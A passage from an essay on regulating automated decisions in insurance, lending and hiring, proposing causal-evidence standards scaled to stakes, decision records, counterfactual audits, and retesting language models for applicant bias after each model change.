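| A small difference in price | A correlation that holds in new data, and an explanation that passes the reversed-finding check |
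| A large difference in price, or a refusal | A trial, a natural experiment, or an adjusted comparison that a realistic hidden factor could not explain away |
| Loss of essential income or housing | A trial or natural experiment, and a person's check of the facts in the case |

Legislators would have to decide what counts as a small difference, and any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. Credit would fail the second standard at our insurer, because carelessness could easily explain the whole correlation. An investigator who relied on the exception for effects of the target would have to show that the suspected conduct causes the fact, and not the reverse.

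The decision-maker would keep a short record of each input's exact definition and source, how the input is supposed to affect the target, the most likely rival explanation, the evidence against that rival, and the next review date. Small firms could rely on shared studies. If an industry body showed that driving experience prevents crashes, insurers would not each need to show it again.

The auditor would then check that nothing outside the list reaches the decision, submit the same application in different styles, and plant a known bias to confirm that the tests can find one. Parts of this already happen:

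| Step | Already practised? |
|---|---|
| Explain each input and the direction of its effect | Yes, in many US insurance filings |
| Tell rejected applicants the main reasons | Yes, by US lenders |
| Decide from a fixed list of facts | Yes, in ordinary credit scoring and California car insurance |
| Change one fact and compare decisions | Mostly by researchers |
| Plant a bias to test the audit | By a few researchers |
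| Explain the reversed finding | Not in the US insurance commissioners' guidance |
| Prove cause, with more proof for higher stakes | Not as a general rule |

Software for the middle of the list is still immature. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that standard fairness toolkits don't generate matched applications or handle the paired results, and proposes a method that does both.

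An approval also has to expire when the model changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models on 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants for real American job openings. Vohra and Ravikiran report that the bias reversed direction between older and newer models. A lender should therefore have to repeat the change-one-fact tests before using a new version of its language model, even if the instructions and the form stay the same. The evidence that income causes repayment would still hold, because it concerns borrowers, not the software.
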